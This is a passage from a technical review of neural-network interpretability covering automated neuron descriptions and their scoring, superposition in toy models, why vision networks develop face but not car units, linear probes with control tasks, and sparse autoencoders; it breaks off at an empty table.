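Someone still has to look at the top examples and decide what they have in common. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that putting all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units through their human test would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the work to GPT-4, which described all 307,200 units that they studied in an older model, GPT-2 XL. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) sets out the steps:

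1. GPT-4 receives the five text excerpts that activated the unit most, each 64 tokens (words or parts of words) long. Every token comes with its activation, rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10. GPT-4 writes a short description of what the unit responds to.
2. Given only this description, GPT-4 guesses the unit's activation for each token in new excerpts.
3. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. Perfect guesses score 1, and guesses unrelated to the activations score about 0.

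This score depends mostly on the strongest activations. If the real values for four tokens are 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the guesses are 0, 9, 0 and 0, the correlation is 0.97, even though the guesses miss the weaker response.

Just over 1,000 descriptions, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. OpenAI's announcement of the work says that the vast majority scored poorly and that GPT-4 still wrote worse descriptions than people did. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, scores also fell in the deeper layers.

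Even the best descriptions were less accurate than their scores suggest. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) used new sentences to test 300 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. Only 64% of the phrases that fitted a description activated the unit, and only 50% of the phrases that activated the unit fitted its description. A supposed "days of the week" unit responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and it also responded in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these 300, descriptions with higher original scores did no better in the new test.

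This happens because the original score used five top excerpts and five random ones. Suppose a unit responds only to "2000" but is described as responding to "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random excerpts does is about 0.5%, so the error almost never affects the score. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by generating sentences to fit each description. The research group EleutherAI makes the same criticism of scores that rely on randomly chosen counterexamples.

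*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) extended automatic descriptions from units to directions found by sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activations into many parts. Researchers now score these descriptions in several ways. In "detection", a language model predicts from the description which whole passages activate the direction. In "fuzzing", it predicts whether the marked words in a passage are the ones that activate the direction.

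van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether these scores are repeatable. They changed one part of the procedure at a time and measured how much of the variation in scores still came from stable differences between directions. A value of 1 means perfectly repeatable scores, and values near 0 (or slightly below) mean that the scores reveal almost nothing lasting about a particular direction. These are the results for Apertus-8B, the larger of their two language models:

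| What changed | Guessing activations | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of examples | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Collection of text | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

Drawing a new sample of examples reshuffled the individual scores almost completely, but this did not show in the averages. In the smaller model, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. A researcher could therefore reasonably report how well a set of directions scores on average, but not that one particular direction is well described, which is the kind of claim needed when searching for a car unit.

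A high fuzzing score is also poor evidence that a description is right. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia, a public website of such descriptions, where the average displayed score was 0.845. A simple rule that ignored the description beat the displayed score in 735 runs and did worse in 89.

Newer systems have changed how descriptions are written more than how they are tested. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several language-model agents to describe units with more than one meaning, but still scores the descriptions by the correlation between guessed and actual activations. *ADAG* (2026) also asks a model to describe how a unit affects the text that follows, which top examples can't show. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) still works from at most five top examples, and tests each description on other strongly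 activating examples and random ones.

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which later appeared as *Beyond Top Activations*, compared five methods for describing units in image networks over the whole range of activations. The team took 100 random units from each of two networks and asked online workers which photographs matched each description. Labelling every image in the dataset would have cost about $108,000. The team reduced this to $720 by choosing the most informative photographs and correcting for the workers' errors, which affected about 13% of answers.

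| Method | How it describes a unit | Average correlation with activations |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Fits a concept from a fixed list to activations at all levels | 0.19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Matches the unit to a concept with a network trained on images and captions | 0.16 |
| MAIA | A language-model agent studies top images and makes or edits others | 0.12 |
| INVERT | Picks the class label that best separates high from low activations | 0.12 |
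| Describe-and-Dissect | A language model describes the top images | 0.12 |

A correlation of 0.19 means the description accounts for about 4% of the variation in the unit's activation. The workers' mistakes probably lowered all five figures, but an automatic version of the test gave the best method only 0.24 and 0.30 on the two networks. MAIA ran on GPT-4o, which is far behind today's models, and a stronger model might describe units more consistently. But a stronger model would not fix the other cause that Oikarinen and colleagues suggest, which is that methods that work from the top images produce descriptions too specific to fit the weaker activations. The best method avoids this by fitting the whole range of activations, but it can only choose concepts from a list made in advance.

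## Why one class gets its own unit and another does not

Few units fit a short description well, and one likely reason is that images contain far more recognisable things than a layer has units. After training, a concept may have its own unit, it may share units with other concepts as one of several overlapping directions, or the network may not represent it at all. A search through single units finds only the concepts that have their own unit.

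In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built networks small enough to work out which of these results training should produce. In their model, the result depends on how rarely concepts appear and how much each one matters to the training objective.

### Two concepts and one unit

Each input to the toy network is a list of numbers, one for each concept. A number is 0 if the concept is absent. If the concept is present, the number is somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The network compresses this list into a smaller number of hidden units and then tries to recover it:

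h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the original list, h holds the activations of the hidden units, and x′ is the recovered list. Each column of the weights W is one concept's direction. Training minimises the average of this error:

error = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

Iᵢ is the importance of concept i, or how much a mistake about it counts. Nobody sets these numbers in a real network, where they stand for how much each concept helps with the training task. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a floppy-ear detector, which would be very useful to a network that has to tell dog breeds apart.

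The smallest interesting case has two concepts and one hidden unit. Call the concepts "face" and "car", and let p be the share of images that contain a face, and also the share that contain a car, with the two appearing independently. There are three natural ways to set the weights:

| Use of the unit | Activation | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Faces only | face | I(car) × (p/3 − p²/4) |
| Cars only | car | I(face) × (p/3 − p²/4) |
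| Shared | face − car | (I(face) + I(car)) × p²/6 |

If the unit represents only faces, the network can do no better for cars than output their average value every time, which gives the error formula in the first row. The shared unit is positive for faces and negative for cars. A face of strength 0.8 gives 0.8, a car of strength 0.6 gives −0.6, and the output layer can recover either one exactly. If both are in the same image, the activation is 0.2, so the network recovers a faint face and no car. The shared unit therefore causes errors only when an image contains both concepts, which happens in a fraction p² of images.

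With the importance of faces fixed at 1, the formulas give:

| Images with each concept | Importance of cars | Error, faces only | Error, cars only | Error, shared | Best use of the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.107 | 0.160 | Faces only |
| 80% | 5 | 0.533 | 0.107 | 0.640 | Cars only |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.0154 | 0.0308 | 0.0025 | Shared |
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.0006 | 0.0308 | 0.0017 | Faces only |

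When both concepts are common, they appear together too often to share a unit, and the more important one gets it. When both are rare, they almost never appear together, so sharing does little harm, unless one matters so little that even rare interference is worse than leaving it out. If the two are equally important, sharing is better whenever each appears in fewer than 57% of images. If cars are a tenth as important as faces, the limit drops to 16%.

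Elhage and colleagues checked this by training ten networks at each of many settings. They varied the importance of the extra concept from 0.1 to 10, and how often both concepts appeared, from every input to one in a hundred. The trained networks followed the predicted pattern, and the change from one arrangement to another was abrupt. A small difference in frequency or importance could therefore determine whether a class has its own unit.

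The 2012 search counted only activations above a threshold, so the shared unit would score well as a face detector, but the search would not show that the unit also represents cars.

### Rare classes and larger layers

All concepts are equally rare in the toy model, but a car may be much rarer than a face. Suppose that faces appear in 30% of images and cars in 1%, and that both have an importance of 1. The loss would be 0.0775 if faces were left out, 0.0033 if cars were left out, and 0.0010 if the two shared. Sharing is still the best choice, but including cars lowers the loss by only 0.0023. With thousands of concepts and limited space, using a unit for something else could easily lower the loss more.

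Leaving out a rare concept increases the network's loss by roughly the concept's importance times its frequency, divided by three. A concept that is ten times rarer must therefore be ten times more important to be equally worth representing. If all concepts are rare, they can share units with little added loss, but if one is much rarer than the rest, leaving it out adds the least loss.

Sharing becomes more complicated with more units. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two hidden units on five concepts of differing importance. When every concept was always present, the two most important each got their own dimension and the network dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two opposite pairs like the face and car above. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. At most one corner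 of a pentagon can line up with a unit, so at least four of the five concepts have no unit of their own, even though the network represents them all.

A concept may also lack its own unit even if it has its own direction, because that direction may run diagonally across several units. Elhage and colleagues argue that directions tend to line up with units only where the network treats units individually, for example by setting each negative activation to zero. The YouTube network applied its penalty to each pooled response separately, which is a reason to expect some alignment there.

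It is uncertain how much of this applies to real networks, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. Their model receives concepts as separate, independent numbers, whereas a network that receives photographs has to construct "car" from pixels. The model still helps us work out what each possible cause would do. Whether a class gets its own unit could depend on how often the class appears, how much its appearance varies, how people frame it in photographs, how many units the network has, and the training objective. Researchers have varied several of these factors for faces, but none of the experiments below measured their effect on a car unit.

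### How often the class appears

In 2012, retraining a network without faces lowered the best face unit's score by nine points, which is still the most direct evidence that frequency matters. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* later compared networks trained on the original ImageNet with networks trained on versions containing fewer or more faces. Units became less selective for faces after training on the version with fewer faces.

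Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, trained AlexNet without any images containing faces. A group of face-selective units formed anyway, and the network was not significantly worse at recognising faces as faces or telling them apart. But these units were less specific to faces than those in a normally trained network.

This result differs from the 2012 one mostly in emphasis. The best unit in the retrained YouTube network still clearly outperformed the best unit in a network with random weights. In both experiments, removing faces from the training images weakened face selectivity but did not eliminate it. Training on animals, dolls and other round objects with dark spots may be enough to produce a rough face unit, which training on real faces then makes more selective. If the same is true of cars, a network trained on few images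 of cars might still have a unit for boxy objects with wheels, which a strict test would not count as a car detector.

Coates and colleagues reasoned that an object in their small-patch experiment would have to appear with some minimum frequency, or the algorithm could treat it as random clutter. Their simplest method fits this explanation because it learned face templates only when faces were common.

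For self-supervised networks, the closest recent experiment changed the frequency of all classes at once. In *Balancing Representations by Identifying and Generating Under-represented Data*, Laitenberger, Kataoka and colleagues (2026) built two training sets of the same size from 100 ImageNet categories. The categories were equally common in one set, while in the other their frequencies fell steeply, based on a profile that ran from 1,280 images for the most common category to 5 for the rarest. They then trained simple classifiers on the networks' outputs for seven other tasks. Average accuracy differed by 0.1 points between the two training sets, well within the variation of 0.6 to 1.5 points between repeat runs.

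Adding generated variants of images from thinly covered regions raised the average by 11.1 points, so the networks had room to improve, though this also enlarged the training set. The number of images per class may therefore matter less than how well the images as a whole cover the range of possible inputs. *Unsupervised Contrastive Learning Using Out-Of-Distribution Data for Long-Tailed Dataset* (2025) treats imbalance as a serious problem for self-supervised training, based on a similar comparison using small CIFAR images with an imbalance ratio of 100.

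Neither comparison tested single units. An average over seven tasks could stay the same even if a rare class lost its unit, especially if the classifiers could still identify that class from a combination of other units. An experiment on cars would have to vary the share of images with cars, keep the rest of the training set fixed, and run the same unit search each time. This would take little computing time on today's computers, and it would be better evidence about the reported failure than any of the results above.

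### How alike the members look and how they are framed

Faces looking at the camera all have two eyes above a nose and a mouth, but a car seen from the front shares very little with the same car seen from the side. In the toy model, this variety splits a class's frequency among its different views. Suppose faces and cars each appear in 5% of frames, but cars come in five equally common views with almost nothing in common at the pixel level. Each view then appears in only 1% of frames, so representing it reduces the error by about a fifth as much as representing faces.

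A network could still learn all five views and combine them into one car unit, but only if the training objective rewarded the combination. An objective based on rebuilding the image does little to reward a unit that ignores the angle, because the positions of the dark and light pixels depend on the view. The pooling in the YouTube network does favor such units, since it groups patterns that tend to occur together. It produced a face unit that tolerated turned heads, but the front and side of a car differ more than two views of a turning head.

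Differences in variety within each class are a plausible explanation, but the evidence is indirect. In 2012, a single template worked much better for faces than for bodies or cats, and the best units also performed best on faces. Faces were probably also the most common of the three, so these results don't show whether variety or frequency made the difference.

Nalagatla and colleagues provide a further hint with their counts of how many of a network's 768 output positions separate a group of images from the rest with a score above 0.70:

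| Group | Test images | DINOv2, no labels | ViT-Base, labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primates | 18 | 30 | 107 |
| Cats | 13 | 26 | 48 |
| Insects | 20 | 6 | 36 |
| Birds | 38 | 1 | 8 |
| Vehicles | 33 | 0 | 3 |
| Dogs | 118 | 0 | 8 |

About three positions should pass for cats by chance alone, and fewer than one for primates, so most of the positions that pass are real. Vehicles, which look very different from each other, have almost none.

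The results for dogs are hard to explain by frequency alone. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, so ViT-Base trained on a great many dog photographs, yet it has far more positions for primates than for dogs. The reason may be that dogs vary a great deal in appearance. Another possible reason is that ViT-Base was also trained to tell the breeds apart, and a position that responds to all dogs alike does not help with that. The table cannot show which of these matters more, and the groups are small.

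A class also has to differ from everything around it. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) used small artificial networks whose inputs they could control exactly. They found that parts of a network specialised only when the features of its environment were meaningfully separable. In photographs, faces may well be easier to separate from other things than cars are, because cars share straight edges, windows and reflections with buildings, buses and trains.

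Framing is the least tested of the causes. The small-patch experiment produced face units from randomly positioned crops, so a face does not have to be whole and centred for a unit to form. But this comparison is between two very different systems, and nobody has trained the same network on well-framed and badly framed versions of the same images. The effect could be larger for cars, because films and home videos often show part of a car at the edge of the picture, or the view from the driver's seat, and a crop showing only a door has little in common with one showing a wheel.

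### How many units there are

When Elhage and colleagues trained toy models on 400 equally important concepts, doubling the number of hidden units doubled the number of concepts learned. Coates and colleagues predicted that extra units would also help with real images, arguing that an algorithm with too few units has to neglect rare events such as objects.

Elhage and colleagues propose defining a feature as a property for which a large enough network will reliably have a unit. On that view, a missing car unit would mean only that the YouTube network was too small. But in the 2013 replication, the network with 11.2 billion weights had worse face, body and cat units than the one with 1.8 billion. The larger network differed in other ways too, but its results are evidence that more capacity is not always enough.

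Béna and Goodman found that specialisation emerged mostly when resources were scarce. They measured it in whole groups of units, so their result doesn't directly contradict the toy model, which concerns how many concepts a network can store. A larger network might store more concepts and still be less likely to keep each one in a particular place. This would explain the 2013 result, although nobody has tested that explanation.

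### What the objective rewards

Importance in the toy model depends on the training task, so two networks trained on the same images could treat cars differently. The YouTube network was trained mainly to reconstruct its input. A distant car covers few pixels and adds little to the reconstruction error, even if a person describing the frame would mention it first. Training a network to tell images apart could give the same car more weight if the car distinguishes one street scene from another. Training with labels can reward a car detector directly, which may partly explain why networks trained with labels had more object detectors in the early comparisons.

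In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) tested the objective more carefully by keeping the network and images the same. They trained AlexNet on ImageNet's 1.2 million images without using the category labels. Their main objective, Barlow Twins, rewards a network for giving similar outputs for two distorted copies of an image, while keeping the numbers in the output from carrying the same information.

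They then used a procedure from brain scanning, comparing each unit's activations for 288 grey pictures of faces with its activations for pictures of bodies, scenes, written words, objects and scrambled images. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of the other categories. They repeated this for bodies, scenes and words, and found selective units for all four categories. Ordinary training with labels also produced all four kinds, as did a second contrastive objective, though with fewer body-selective units.

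They ran the same procedure on an untrained network. These are the results for the first of AlexNet's two large hidden layers near the output, which has 4,096 units:

| | Trained without labels | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Units selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words | 35.7% | 14.6% |
| Average strength of selectivity (t value) | 13.4 | 6.6 |
| Selectivity held up on a second set of pictures | Yes | No |

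As in the 2012 search, some units passed the test even with random weights. These could be told apart from real concept detectors using the second set of pictures, which were in colour and differed in content.

The criterion is also much weaker than the one for a detector. With 288 pictures on each side, a t value of 13.4 means that the two averages differ by about 1.1 standard deviations. If the activations follow a bell curve, a picture from the preferred category would give a higher activation than one from the other side in about 79% of pairs, which is an area under the ROC curve of 0.79. Such a unit is selective, but far less so than one that responds to faces and little else.

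Units for faces and for words emerged even though ImageNet has no face category and Prince and colleagues describe letters and words as relatively scarce in it. They think that the four categories got units because their images are unusually distinctive among natural images. They also suggest that there were few body units because ImageNet lacks variety in poses and social interactions. If so, variety within a class can help it gain units, at least when the network is trained to tell similar images apart. More varied views of cars might then produce more car-related units, each for a different kind of view.

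We can't tell from the study whether the network had a car unit. The "object" category consisted only of cars and guitars, so a unit selective for that category might respond to either or both. A unit that responded only to cars would also be harder to detect, because the guitars would lower its average response to the category.

Training a network to rebuild pixels may favour final-layer units that respond to low-level patterns. *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to find directions in several vision networks and match them to regions of the human brain. For most networks, the best matches in the last layer responded to the kind of image that most activates the brain region. But in the masked autoencoder, which rebuilds hidden patches of an image, and in SAM, which outlines objects, the matches for body, scene and word regions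 responded to low-level patterns.

The masked autoencoder is the closest modern counterpart to the YouTube network, so this is some evidence that the training objective is responsible. But the comparison uses only the top five images for each direction and covers only the last layer, which may not contain such a network's most useful features. The YouTube network also had units for faces, bodies and cats in its top layer, so a network trained to reconstruct pixels can still develop object units.

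### The same pattern in the brain

The human visual system also seems to favour a few categories. In *Domain specificity in visual cortex*, Downing and colleagues (2006) scanned 12 people viewing scenes and 19 categories of object, then the broadest survey of its kind. They confirmed that one region responds selectively to faces, another to scenes and a third to bodies, but reported no such region for cars.

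This looks a lot like the published results for the YouTube network, which had units for faces and bodies, and like the four kinds of unit that Prince and colleagues found. The similarity goes beyond the list of categories. Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, compared face and scene units in self-supervised networks with the corresponding brain regions, using a broad set of images that varied in properties such as curvature, real-world size, and whether the object was alive. The units reproduced most of the known preferences of those regions. So general learning from images, with no built-in preference for faces, can account for much of what makes these regions distinctive.

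In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) used labels to train networks to recognise both faces and objects. The networks separated into one system for faces and another for objects, although nothing in the design required this. Prince and colleagues cite related work by Dobs in which networks trained only to categorise objects failed to tell individual faces apart, which suggests that the two tasks need different features.

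Dobs and colleagues also found separation for other visual categories, to varying degrees. The parallel with the brain begins to weaken here, because specialisation was widespread in their networks, while Downing and colleagues found only a few clearly selective brain regions. The networks' training also rewarded the distinctions directly. A person has to recognise hundreds of individual faces but seldom needs to tell apart hundreds of individual cars, and this difference could explain a face region without a car region. It would not explain the missing car unit in the YouTube network, because that network's objective did not give extra reward for recognising individuals of any kind.

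A brain region also differs from a unit in that it is closer to a group of related detectors than to a single one. *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* separates the responses of three regions into components and finds 8 in the face region, 20 in the body region and 10 in the scene region. The components in the body region distinguish whole bodies, arms, hands and faces.

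Selectivity in these regions also doesn't show which training images a network needs. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* describes networks trained to predict the activity of particular brain regions. The networks fitted to face and body regions kept their selectivity even when the training images showed no people. But the activity came from brains with a lifetime of experience with people, so the networks may have acquired that selectivity from the recordings.

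The missing car region is even weaker evidence, because a brain scan averages over very many cells. A scan could miss all the car-selective cells if they were scattered among others, whereas a search through a network's units would find each one. People recognise cars without a dedicated region, and researchers can identify many categories from patterns of activity across the visual cortex, including in regions that respond most strongly to something else.

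## Finding a concept that is spread over many units

InceptionV1, an image classifier trained with ImageNet's labels, has a car detector in one of its layers. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, found from the weights that this unit responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no car detector, but information about cars is spread over several of its units that respond mainly to dogs.

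Olah and colleagues call this superposition. They explain that cars and dogs seldom appear in the same photograph, so they can share units without much confusion, which matches the toy model in the last section. *Zoom In* describes the connections but gives no figures for how many dog units carry the car signal or how strongly they carry it.

A simplified layer shows what this does to a search. InceptionV1 really does have separate units for dog heads facing left and right, and later units that respond to both. The activations here are invented:

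| Image | A: dog heads facing left | B: dog heads facing right | C: all dog heads | A + B − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog facing left | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Dog facing right | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Car | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a test has equal numbers of the four kinds of image, so always answering "no car" is right 75% of the time. With a threshold of 2, unit A responds to every car but also to every dog facing left, so its accuracy is also 75%. With a threshold of 5, it responds only to dogs, and its accuracy drops to 50%. Unit B has the same scores, and unit C doesn't respond to cars at all. All three units respond most strongly to dogs. A search through single units would therefore find no car detector, even though A + B − C identifies cars without error.

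The result also depends on the distractors. Without any dogs in the test, unit A would look like a perfect car detector.

Polysemantic units make it harder to trace how a network works, as well as to search it for concepts. Pictures computed for one such unit in InceptionV1 showed both cats and car bodies, and Olah and colleagues found no visual feature shared by the cats and cars that excite it. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them could stand for any of 25 connections between meanings.

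### Linear probes

A linear probe finds a combination like A + B − C automatically. It is a small classifier that takes a layer's activations as its input, and a researcher fits it in three steps:

1. Run labelled images through the network and record the layer's activations, a₁ to aₙ, for each one. The network's own weights stay fixed.
2. Choose probe weights w₁ to wₙ and a bias b that make the formula below give values near 1 for cars and near 0 for everything else.
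3. Score the probe on images that played no part in the fitting.

p(car) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b))

Fitting the probe minimises the average of −log p for cars and −log(1 − p) for other images, where p is the probability the probe assigns to "car". This penalises confident mistakes most. In the example, weights of +1, +1 and −1 with a bias of −3 give a total of 3 for cars and −3 for other images, so p is 95% for cars and 5% for the rest.

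Probes need the same baselines as single units. Researchers should credit training for a hidden-layer probe's accuracy only if the probe clearly outperforms both a probe on the pixels and a probe on the same layer of an untrained network.

Such a probe could help show whether the network in the reported car failure had never learned about cars or had spread the concept over many units. Nobody appears to have published one for the YouTube network's top layer.

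Current image networks usually contain the information needed to detect a concept. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) fitted linear probes to tell apart 100 ImageNet categories, where guessing would be right 1% of the time. With DINOv3, which learned without labels, 18 of 19 probes were more than 90% accurate. Some of these probes used the network's own activations, and others used those activations after sparse autoencoders had split them up.

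A low score is less conclusive. Suppose two units are either both active or both inactive for cars, while exactly one of them is active for everything else. No weighted sum of the two can separate cars from the rest, though a slightly more complicated classifier could.

### Control tasks

Using a more complicated classifier as the probe brings a different risk. Because the probe learns from labels, it might learn the task by itself and use the layer only as a description of the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this.

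"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied ELMo, a language model, with probes that label each word as one of 45 parts of speech. The control task gave every distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. For example, "dog" might always be labelled a preposition. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word goes with which label.

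| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference "selectivity", which here describes the probe, not a unit. All three probes look equally good on the real labels, but the large one can memorise random answers nearly as well as it can read grammar. On a second task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a probe with a large hidden layer did slightly better with random answers (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%).

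The controls can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but the gap between its accuracy on real labels and on random labels was larger on the second layer (31.4 points) than on the first (26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer because the word itself is easier to identify there.

Random labels also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one label in the control task. The best solution to the control task is pure memorisation, so the control may be too unlike the real task for a fair comparison. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where the control gave the wrong result. Its new probe reached 74.5% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of the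 probes compared, but the study's other tests indicated the opposite.

Researchers still use controls, but fit them more closely to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting each state's position. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, and the area under the ROC curve was higher by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

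A similar control for cars might shuffle the labels among street scenes, to check that the probe isn't simply recognising streets.

### Limiting the probe to a few units

An ordinary linear probe can show that a layer carries information about cars, but not how many units carry it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) therefore limits the probe to k units and fixes every other weight at zero. With k = 1, this is close to searching for a single detector, and raising k shows how much the additional units contribute.

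Choosing the units is difficult because a layer of 2,048 units contains about 1.4 billion sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the units whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the concept. For small k, they then used an algorithm that provably finds the best set among the units they had kept. For larger k, they repeatedly fitted a probe and dropped the units with the smallest weights until k units remained.

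They looked for more than 100 properties of text in seven language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Some concepts seemed to have their own unit. One unit was active for French text. Another responded to the word "return" in Go code, but not in other programming languages. Most of these units were in the middle layers.

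In early layers, a concept was often spread over several units. The phrase "social security" means something that neither word means alone, and the team found three units in one layer that responded to the phrase but mostly not to either word in other phrases. Each unit also responded to many unrelated phrases, some more strongly than to "social security". Because these unrelated phrases differed from unit to unit, the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the team checked.

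A score that rises with k doesn't always mean superposition. A network could have one unit for each type of athlete, and a probe for "athlete" would then need several units even if each had a single clear meaning. The imaginary network with five flawless units for five views of a car would produce the same pattern. The next table compares that network with one that spreads the concept of a car thinly over many units. Cars appear in 35.2% of the images, the same proportion as faces in the 2012 face test. In the second network, each unit's average activation is one standard deviation higher for cars than for other images, and the units vary independently.

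| Units the probe may use | One flawless car unit | Five flawless units, one per view | Cars spread thinly over many units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 71.8% | 72.2% |
| 2 | 100% | 78.9% | 78.0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 87.7% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |

The last two networks are almost impossible to tell apart by examining only one or two units. Gurnee and colleagues suggest checking which units are active together. If each unit responds to one view of a car, a photograph of a car activates one of them strongly and leaves the others inactive. If the car signal is spread thinly across the units, the photograph tends to activate all of them slightly.

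That check fails for concepts that combine several conditions. The team found one unit that detects whether a person is female and another that detects whether a person is alive. A probe for living female footballers might need those two units and a third for football, all active together, even if there is no superposition.

The examples without the concept matter as much in training a probe as in searching for a single unit. If the test for "politician" compares politicians' names with random words, a unit that responds to people in general will pass. One unit scored above 0.95 for the titles of research papers, but less than half of its activations were on titles, and the rest were on section headings. A probe for cars would need plenty of buses, lorries and empty roads among its examples without cars.

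Gurnee and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. Larger models tended to need fewer units for programming languages and for facts about people, but about the same number for parts of speech. Some concepts could need more units in a larger model. A small model might have one unit for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate units for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting online. Such splitting may be another reason why single units were worse in the larger YouTube network of 2013.

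### Sparse autoencoders

Probes require a list of concepts and labelled examples of each, but a sparse autoencoder can be used to look for directions without labels. It is an autoencoder whose input is another network's activations. Its internal code is usually much longer than the input, so the code has room for more concepts than the layer has units.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic was then selling. For a list of activations x, the autoencoder computes how active each direction i is, and then rebuilds x:

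fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Here eᵢ holds the weights that detect direction i, dᵢ is the direction itself, and cᵢ and b are biases. Training minimises the average of this error:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding and the second penalises activity, as in the YouTube network. The second term multiplies each activation by the length of its direction. Otherwise, the program could avoid the penalty without changing the result by making every fᵢ tiny and every dᵢ huge.

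The three-unit layer of dogs and cars shows how this can recover a concept. A car gives the activations 3, 3 and 0. If the autoencoder's directions were the original units, describing a car would take two active directions, with a penalty of 3 + 3 = 6. A single direction pointing equally along A and B describes the same car with a penalty of √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2. The penalty therefore favours a direction for cars, even though no input is labelled as a car. Similarly, a dog facing left would have a penalty of 18 with the original units and about 12.7 with its own direction.

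In Claude 3 Sonnet, an average of fewer than 300 directions were active for each token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations. One direction responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text.

A search through units would have missed most of these directions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* compares a random sample of the directions with every unit in the earlier layers, and for 82% of them, no unit had a correlation above 0.3. Descriptions written by a language model also predicted activations better for 100 random directions than for 100 random units.

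The names of these directions fit their strongest activations best. An online critique, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that most of the text that activates the "Golden Gate Bridge" direction has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that weaker activations are less specific, and that this direction also responds to similar bridges and other landmarks. They argue that the strongest activations matter most because those have the largest effect on the model's behaviour. That is reasonable for explaining what the model does, but a detector must also be judged on its false alarms, which may be mostly weak activations.

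### Which concepts get a direction

To look for a concept, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short text naming it and took an autoencoder's five most active directions at the last token. A language model described each direction, and a person judged whether any description was specific to the concept. The largest autoencoder had directions for only about 60% of London boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of them when asked.

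They then compared the results with how often each name appears in text similar to the autoencoders' training data, using 100 to 200 concepts each from chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Common concepts nearly always had a direction and rare ones usually did not. The frequency that separated the two groups was similar for all four kinds of concept, and larger autoencoders had directions for rarer concepts.

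The number that matters is how many directions actually work. The team counted a direction as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Directions in the autoencoder | Dead | Working directions |
|---|---|---|
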